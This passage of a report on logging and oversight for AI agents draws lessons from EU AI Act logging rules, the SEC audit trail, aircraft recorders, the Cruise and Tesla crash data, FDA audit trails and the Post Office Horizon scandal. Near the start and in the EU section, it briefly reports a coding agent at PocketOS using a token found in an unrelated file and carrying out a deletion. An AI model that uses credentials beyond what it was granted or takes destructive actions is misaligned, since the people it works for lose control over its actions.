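A log detailed enough to be useful is also worth stealing. A full log of the referral agent would contain letters, diagnoses, addresses and staff names. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's guidance on agent security treats logs as a possible target for attackers and calls for protecting them separately.

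The log should record each access token's identifier and permissions but not the token itself. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and an agent could do the same with a working token it found in a log.

The hospital could store each letter once, in the patient's record, and put only its hash and location in the log. This reduces the number of copies, but if someone deletes the letter, it can't be recovered from the hash. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields and limiting access by purpose. An engineer investigating slow bookings, for example, could see times and error codes but no diagnoses. An agent's users may need their own view. OpenAI has proposed giving them a ledger of what the agent did for them, which they can check without approving every step.

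### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

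Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and report serious incidents. A hospital whose vendor hosts the log may not control it, so the hospital's contract should guarantee access.

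Six months can be too short a time to keep logs needed for tracing medical errors. Researchers in the Swedish breast screening trial waited up to two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. If the logs had been deleted after six months, nobody could have traced most of those errors.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems, and postponed them. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates:

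| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, including some in employment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's system could fall in the second group if it counts as a medical device. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would normally fall in neither group, so Article 12 wouldn't have covered that deletion even without the delay. An agent used in a listed field can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it only does narrow procedural or preparatory work and doesn't profile people.

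Systems for listed uses that are on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. The exemption leaves a gap because an older system may lack the logs that would show whether anyone had substantially modified it.

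### The two logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for the technical side of AI logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described them in June 2026.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft of the international standard. Under the draft, a system would write log entries during normal operation, when automatic monitoring detects a problem, and when a person intervenes. For each error, the log would show how serious it was, whether the system tried again, and whom it notified. The draft doesn't prescribe a format, so two firms could follow it and still be unable to match their entries.

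The vote on that draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ended on 10 February 2026. The standard had reached its final draft by June. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still shows the European version as a final draft.

The European standard is further behind. CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk deadline. Companies that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, but only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

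Two parts of the CEN draft would help in the hospital's case. If a possible harm is irreversible, such as the loss of sight, the provider must keep logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm, which may take far longer than six months. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the hospital's agent could log that no confirmation had arrived from the scheduling company within an hour.

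However, the draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as being able to check that the system was working as the version on the market should, and within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than explaining one bad decision, because an agent could pass that check and still leave out the word "urgent".

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities markets already have a system for linking records across firms. In the flash crash of May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Gensler (2023), then the chair of the SEC, recalled that regulators had no readily available data that combined orders from different markets. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single audit trail. The exchanges did not report that the system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, was fully in place until July 2024.

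The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the audit trail links the records of an order. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order, and attach an identifier to each event. A central database uses these identifiers to join the events into a chain and gives the whole order a single number. Older records were hard to combine, partly because they didn't always share identifiers.

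When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it. Some trading firms want to end this duplication to save money, and the SEC has asked whether reports from one side would be as accurate. For agents, the second report would be worth keeping, because without the scheduling company's entry S1, nobody could check that the request arrived as the hospital sent it.

The system has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. This is partly because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year. If the two counts are comparable, the volume was more than ten times what was planned and the budget less than five times, so the cost per record was lower than planned. Moving older raw data to cheaper storage and relaxing the deadlines for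 linking orders helped reduce the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

Privacy caused a separate dispute because the original plan required the database to hold investors' names, addresses and social security numbers. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC dropped these requirements in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had stored. Regulators can still use a coded number to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers for the customer's name. Hospitals and scheduling companies could do the same by sharing a code for each patient and keeping the names in their own records.

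On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data as now. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that most firms' clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, and that comments are due by 25 January 2027.

The SEC can require common identifiers and accurate clocks because it regulates the whole market. No single regulator has that power over all the firms whose agents exchange tasks, so for now the hospital and the scheduling company would have to write these requirements into their contract.

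## Recorders and crash investigation in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators also set recording rules for a whole industry, but after a serious accident an independent investigator takes the recorders, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer controls the records. The investigator works out what happened and publishes the findings. Regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

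### From the recorder to a binding fix

A large airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 of these for modern airliners and require the recorder to keep the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, radio calls and other sounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that background sounds can help investigators work out engine speed and the timing of events. Under the usual crash standard, the recorders' memory must survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

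Under Annex 13 to the main international aviation treaty, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and other countries can take part. After an Indonesian airliner crashed in 2018, for example, Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, helped Indonesia download and analyse the recorders. The US investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has been fully independent of the regulator, the FAA, since 1975, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA can require operators to make them by issuing an airworthiness directive.

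Annex 13 limits the purpose of an investigation to preventing accidents and excludes assigning blame. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. People are more likely to admit mistakes to investigators who won't punish them. But a bereaved family has to prove fault separately in court.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

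Since 1976 pilots and other aviation staff have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a confusing instruction. If a clerk in the hospital noticed an urgent letter marked routine, corrected the label and told nobody, staff at other hospitals with the same software would not learn of the error.

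### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Divers found the flight data recorder within days. A month after the crash, DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reported that the data showed the pilots struggling against an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down.

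The system, called MCAS, was meant to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* explains that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. The recorder stored readings from the sensors on both sides of the aircraft, and they differed by about 20 degrees. It also stored the pilots' commands to the tail separately from the automatic ones, so investigators could tell which movements the software caused.

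The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). In the last 30 seconds or so, the pilots' corrections became weaker. Fortune (2018) noted that the flight data couldn't show what the pilots were thinking and that the voice recorder, then still missing, might help. Divers found it in January 2019, and it helped explain the weaker corrections by showing that the captain had just handed control to the first officer.

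The flight data recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, when the same fault occurred. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Indonesia's final report classed the earlier flight as a serious incident that should have been investigated, but the airline had let the aircraft fly again.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. It didn't require any change to MCAS. In an analysis the following month, which a congressional committee later made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was still working on new software when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

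The first evidence linking the crashes came from outside the recorders. Satellite tracking showed that the second aircraft had climbed and dived much like the first, and a part from the wreckage showed that the tail had been set to push the nose down. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

French investigators then downloaded the Ethiopian recorders. Ethiopia's preliminary report, published in April, stated that the left sensor had shown an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. Four automatic nose-down commands followed. One had no effect, because the crew had cut power to the motor, and investigators could tell this because the recorder stored the command and the tail's movement separately. (An agent's log should likewise contain both the tool call and its result.)

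After the first crash, Boeing could point to Lion Air's poor maintenance and the crew's mistakes, both of which the final report criticised. The second crash involved a different airline and crew but the same sequence of a false reading and repeated nose-down commands, which made the shared design a much more likely cause.

The recorders couldn't show why Boeing had let one sensor control MCAS or why the FAA had approved it. The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators traced the approval partly to assumptions about pilots' responses that followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Evidence about these decisions came from certification documents, emails and interviews.

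During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and had allowed it to operate at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the low-speed change, misleading the staff responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Similarly, the hospital's log could show that a model ignored the second page of a letter, but not why the vendor released the model without testing it on two-page letters. To find out why, an investigator would need the vendor's test reports and the record of who approved the release.

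### The overwritten recording of flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely and nobody died. The flight data recorder held about 68 hours of data, including the whole flight. But the surviving cockpit audio begins about 80 minutes after the panel came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

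The voice recorder was designed to keep at least two hours of audio and then record over the oldest. In a crash, it usually loses power and stops, which preserves the last two hours. After a safe landing, it keeps running until someone cuts the power. The airline's manual included an instruction to do so if possible, but the crew didn't. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy first said that maintenance staff had reached the recorder "right at about the two-hour mark" (Cyprus Mail, 2024), but the times in the final report suggest that it ran for more than three hours after the blowout.

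The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk over the cabin phone. Because the audio was lost, the NTSB couldn't tell whether noise alone was the reason, so it didn't know whether to recommend new equipment, a new procedure or better training.

A different missing record led to the accident. Boeing staff had opened the panel at the factory for a repair, then closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Company rules required staff to record the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody did. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the panel. Investigators could therefore attribute the accident to failures in Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, but could not identify who left out the bolts. The FAA issued an emergency directive requiring inspections on 6 January, long before investigators reached this conclusion.

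The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 in which it lost cockpit audio because the recorder had overwritten it. Ten involved runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. These often end safely, so the aircraft may fly again before anyone realises how serious the incident was. In 2018, the board recommended 25-hour voice recorders for new aircraft. International standards and European rules already required them on large aircraft built from 2021, but the FAA didn't adopt its own rule until February 2026.

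| Aircraft | 25-hour voice recorder required |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27 tonnes or more that must carry a voice recorder | If built from February 2027 |
| Smaller new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If built from February 2029 |
| Airliners already in service | By May 2030, under a 2024 law |

Choosing a long retention period at the start is much cheaper than extending it later. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one when installed during manufacture. Replacing an existing recorder costs about $25,000 for the unit alone, or roughly $582 million across the current fleet of 23,273 aircraft.

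Pilots' unions objected that longer recordings would capture private conversations and earlier, unrelated flights. Some commenters warned that crews might censor themselves and communicate less well. The FAA can't use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but it doesn't control what airlines do with recorders returned to them. A hospital that logs everything its clerks do would face the same objection, and a regulator's promises wouldn't bind the hospital.

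### Cruise's incomplete account

Carmakers usually control much more of the evidence than aircraft manufacturers do. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. US law gives the car's owner or lessee the rights to this data. But the video and the record of what the driving software detected are usually in the maker's own format or on its servers. Fortune (2018) reported that US investigators couldn't read such data from a crashed Tesla without the company's cooperation.

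Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the taxi tried to pull over because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

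Cruise had full video of the crash, but its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". They had trouble playing it in some meetings because of a poor internet connection, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud.

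California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than these penalties, which total about $2.1 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Giving the regulator a direct copy of the data would have prevented the omission, provided someone there reviewed all of it, but no change to the car's recorder would have.

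### The Tesla data that a hacker recovered

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected, and that Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database too.

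The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found that Tesla had received the complete snapshot, though the company maintained during the lawsuit that it never had. In 2024 the victims' lawyers recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the police and hired a hacker to examine a copy of its contents. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with the confirmation from Tesla's server. This evidence was outside Tesla's control and contradicted its account, like the second records that expose a false agent log. The data survived partly by luck, because the police had kept the computer for five years and new data hadn't overwritten it.

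The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay for recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the data helped its case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

Each side had an argument based on the recovered data, which showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, which leaves very little time to react. But a driver watching the road might have seen the vehicle and the pedestrian before the software detected them. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending.

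In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because it considered the evidence about missing data "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". The judge refused in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July three states filed a brief supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict overturned, lists the appeal as pending.

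Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* shows that the judge sanctioned Tesla in a different case, about a 2021 crash that killed two other people. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* incorrectly states that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over this data.

### Recorders and crash reports for automated driving

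United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which the EU and Japan apply, require a recorder that stores the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or is overridden by the driver. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, intended to cover about six months of use. These entries help to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but they don't include what the cameras detected, so they couldn't explain why a car failed to brake.

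Recording overrides matters because someone can give a misleading account even when the system was on. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that Autopilot was on, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB, which also investigates some road crashes, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A recorder that stored only "on" or "off" might not have shown the override.

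US standards don't require event data recorders to log whether an automated system was driving. Companies must instead report certain crashes to NHTSA under an order first issued in 2021. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious ones, such as those involving a death. The order covers crashes where the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so it includes those where the system switched off just before impact.

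NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but the companies write them and can ask the agency to withhold details as confidential. The reports also don't show how far each company's cars have driven, so if one company reports 20 crashes and another reports 10, readers can't tell which has the safer system.

### Which of these features AI has

| Feature in aviation | AI systems in general |
|---|---|
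| Required recorder | EU logging duties for some high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Independent investigator | Only in some fields, such as transport |
| Published findings | Mostly companies' own accounts, court records and databases built from news reports |
| Confidential near-miss reports | No common scheme across the industry |
| Binding fixes | Some powers, mainly in the EU and in regulated products |

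Reporting duties have come first. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties concern grave harm or serious failures of security or control, so one letter marked routine would probably not qualify. If the hospital's system counts as a medical device, its maker may have to report the patient's loss of sight under the rules for those devices.

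Under these duties, the company still describes its own failure, as Cruise did. An outside evaluator such as METR can see more, but it works inside Anthropic only with the company's agreement. An accident investigator can take the recorders without the airline's consent. The equivalent for an AI system would be a legal power to make the vendor preserve the model version, instructions and logs as soon as someone reports serious harm. Without this power, the vendor could replace the model before anyone tested it.

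If the model were preserved, AI investigators could rerun it hundreds of times with one input changed. Aviation investigators lack this advantage because they cannot repeat a crash.

The EU can already require a provider to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, which is the closest AI equivalent of an airworthiness directive. But a binding order can be too weak, as the 737 MAX shows. The FAA issued a directive nine days after the first crash, but it left the dangerous software in place.

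A near-miss scheme would be easier to start than an investigation agency, because it needs no power to seize evidence. Hospitals that use the same software could send reports to an outside body that removes the names and warns the other hospitals. Employers and regulators would both need to promise staff that honest reports wouldn't be used to punish them.

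## Medicines records and the Post Office Horizon system

Accident investigators can take an aircraft's recorders away from the airline, but drug manufacturers keep their own laboratory records, and the UK's Post Office controlled the computer accounts it used as evidence against the people running its branches. Inspectors have used drug companies' records to uncover false test results. Courts convicted hundreds of innocent people partly on the basis of the Post Office's records. Both kinds of system logged who did what and when, but they differed in who could change a record, whether the change showed, who checked the records and who could challenge them.

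### US rules for medicines records

A manufacturer tests each batch of a drug before selling it. An inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who visits a year later has to rely mainly on the records of those tests. Since 1997, a regulation called 21 CFR Part 11 has set conditions for keeping such records on computers. It requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that show when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Companies must also restrict access to authorised people and be able to give the FDA complete copies of the records.

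Part 11 doesn't require a hash chain or a copy of the log outside the company, so an administrator with full control of the system might still alter the trail unnoticed. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018; CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice) reduces this risk by recommending that the people who can alter files and settings not be the people responsible for the results.

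The same guidance contains the FDA's test for a trustworthy record, known as ALCOA. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format* quotes the test as requiring data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate.

| Requirement | Question about a laboratory result | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who ran the test or made the change? | Three analysts share one login |
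| Legible | Can other people read it? | The file opens only in software the company has thrown away |
| Contemporaneous | Did the analyst record it at the time? | The analyst fills in Monday's weights on Friday |
| Original | Is it the first record, or a true copy? | The company keeps a printed summary and deletes the instrument's data |
| Accurate | Is it correct? | The analyst types 260 mg for a sample that weighed 250 mg |

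Logging software can do a lot to secure the first four, but to check accuracy, someone has to compare the entry with other evidence.

Many companies do less than the rule requires. In a post for ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, Buta calls the audit-trail clause one of the industry's most under-implemented requirements for computer systems. Many teams think it is enough to log who changed what, and when. The FDA may have contributed to this in 2003, when it announced that it would not normally enforce the clause by itself while it reconsidered the rule. Its other rules on manufacturing records still applied.

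### One laboratory result

Suppose a drug should make up 20% of a tablet's weight, and the manufacturer may sell a batch only if a sample contains 95% to 105% of the expected amount. An analyst crushes some tablets and weighs out 250 mg of powder, which should contain 50 mg of the drug. An instrument measures 49 mg, so the correct result is 98%. But the analyst types the weight as 260 mg. The software therefore calculates the expected amount as 52 mg and reports a result of 94.2%, which is below the 95% limit.

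The analyst notices the mistake and corrects it. The audit trail now contains these entries:

| Time | Who | Event | Old value | New value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Analyst 7 | Entered the sample weight | | 260 mg | |
| 10:03 | Software | Calculated the result | | 94.2%, fail | |
| 10:20 | Analyst 7 | Changed the sample weight | 260 mg | 250 mg | Typing error |
| 10:20 | Software | Recalculated the result | 94.2%, fail | 98.0%, pass | |
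| 15:40 | Reviewer 2 | Approved the change | | | Matches the balance's printout |

A dishonest analyst could make the same change and give the same reason to pass a weak batch. The reviewer therefore has to check the printout from the balance, which recorded the weight before anyone typed it. If the printout showed 260 mg, the audit trail would show who entered the false weight and when. If the software had replaced the old weight without keeping a record of it, the reviewer would see an ordinary result of 98% and might never ask for the printout.

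The FDA also expects companies to review audit trails. Sidley's *US FDA issues final guidance in response to continued lapses* (2018) explains that if a regulation requires a company to review data before releasing a batch, it should review the related audit trails at the same time. Otherwise, it should decide how often to review them based on its knowledge of the process and a risk assessment, according to *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*.

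The audit trail is especially useful against "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory repeats a test until it gets a pass and then reports only that result. Suppose a batch is too weak, but measurement error gives each test a 20% chance of passing it. With five tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If only one of the five is a pass, a reviewer who sees all the results would notice the four fails and ask why the laboratory had ignored them. A vendor can similarly improve its chance of a good report by trying several auditors and showing buyers only the best result.

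### Able Laboratories

In 2005 FDA inspectors found that staff at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had replaced failing test results with passing ones by substituting samples, altering weights and changing how the software processed the measurements. The laboratory's software still held the electronic data, so the inspectors could compare it with the results the company had reported.

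The audit trails did not protect patients until someone outside Able compared them with the reported results. The company's own quality staff could have done this earlier, but they did not review the trails before releasing batches. Able recalled its entire product range in May 2005 and soon went bankrupt. Four former employees later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

Similar problems have continued. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) noted that the FDA had issued a growing number of warning letters about data integrity since 2014. The letters described laboratories that ran "unofficial" tests, threw away results or repeated tests until a sample passed. Some staff had disabled audit trails at the time of an inspection, and some had signed batch records for reviews they had not done. Inspectors can catch such conduct, but the letters don't show how often they miss it, since a company that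 deletes both a result and every trace of the test may never receive one.

### The EU's Annexes 11 and 22

The EU's equivalent guidance on computer systems is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The current version dates from 2011. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision that would expand it from five pages to 19, according to Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. A draft of a new Annex 22, on AI, appeared the same day.

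Annex 22 would require a manufacturer to define what each AI model is for, choose suitable performance measures and control the quality of the training and test data. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the manufacturer would also have to control changes, monitor performance in use and provide for human review where necessary. These duties resemble the checks in the hospital example, where staff run control letters after every change and specialists reread a sample.

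The draft also stated that manufacturers should not use generative AI, including language models, in critical applications. Many companies objected and wanted rules based on the intended use and its risks instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion and arranged a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

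Neither annex was final in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to the drug industry. The agency's work plan sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for Annex 11 (GMP Publishing, *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide*). Inspectors will continue to use the 2011 text until the revision takes effect.

### How Horizon created false shortfalls

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local Post Office branches, often inside a shop. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in these branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If staff counted less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster.

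A fault that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how the software could create a shortfall. A sub-postmaster tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The recorded total was £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu later found 112 cases of this fault at 88 branches over about five years.

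A log of such a fault could pass most of the FDA's test, because the entries would be legible, made at the time and linked to a user. But they would be wrong, recording four transfers when there had been only one.

At the end of each accounting period, sub-postmasters had to make good any shortfall, accept it as a debt or declare that the money was there. Some declared money they didn't have so that they could keep the branch open, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. It brought most of the cases in England and Wales itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

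In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. Before the trial, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, without success. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer evidence from criminal trials in England and Wales unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from IALS, a legal research institute in London, quotes the replacement rule that, without evidence to the contrary, courts would "presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".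 The Commission counted computers as mechanical instruments. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted section 69 repealed.

A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that the computer was faulty. Sub-postmasters had only a branch terminal and their own paperwork. Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office decided which data to request for a prosecution.

It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the news site Post Office Scandal, states that nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. The presumption may still have influenced lawyers and judges, who had little reason to demand proof that the law did not require.

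Section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions either. In a 1992 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office or Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon. Neither rule, by itself, makes a prosecutor hand over evidence that a system has faults. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults would address that problem more directly.

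### Remote changes and the 2019 judgment

Sub-postmasters won access to much better evidence when 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Sir Peter Fraser, ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement also had serious faults.

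The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could carry the sub-postmaster's user ID, so an ID in the log was weak evidence that the named person had made the transaction. As late as 2015, the Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could alter branch records remotely.

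Fujitsu kept an archive of transactions, protected by codes that would reveal later changes to the stored files. The Post Office could request extracts but in many prosecutions did not, and sub-postmasters could not request them. Even a complete extract could include duplicate or inserted entries, because the codes protected these in the same way as genuine ones.

The claimants got more help from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, and from reports in which Fujitsu engineers described individual problems and what they had done about them. Experts could compare these records with the branch accounts and find shortfalls that the software had caused. The evidence that Horizon was at fault had existed for years, but not in the extracts that the Post Office usually showed to courts.

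Earlier checks had found parts of the problem. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported two faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended the firm's contract two years later. Unlike an air accident investigator, the firm had no legal power to demand records or to continue without its client's consent.

### Convictions, deaths and redress

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives the main figures from the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty.

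Courts had overturned only about a tenth of the convictions by early 2024, when the government decided that individual appeals were too slow. Parliament then passed a law that quashed most of the rest at once.

*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that the schemes had paid £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants by that date. This is an average of about £125,000 each. The largest share, £1,026 million, went through a scheme for people who had covered false shortfalls but had no conviction, so a count of convictions alone leaves out most of the people Horizon harmed. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. Sub-postmasters who faced wrongful prosecution have until summer 2027 to apply.

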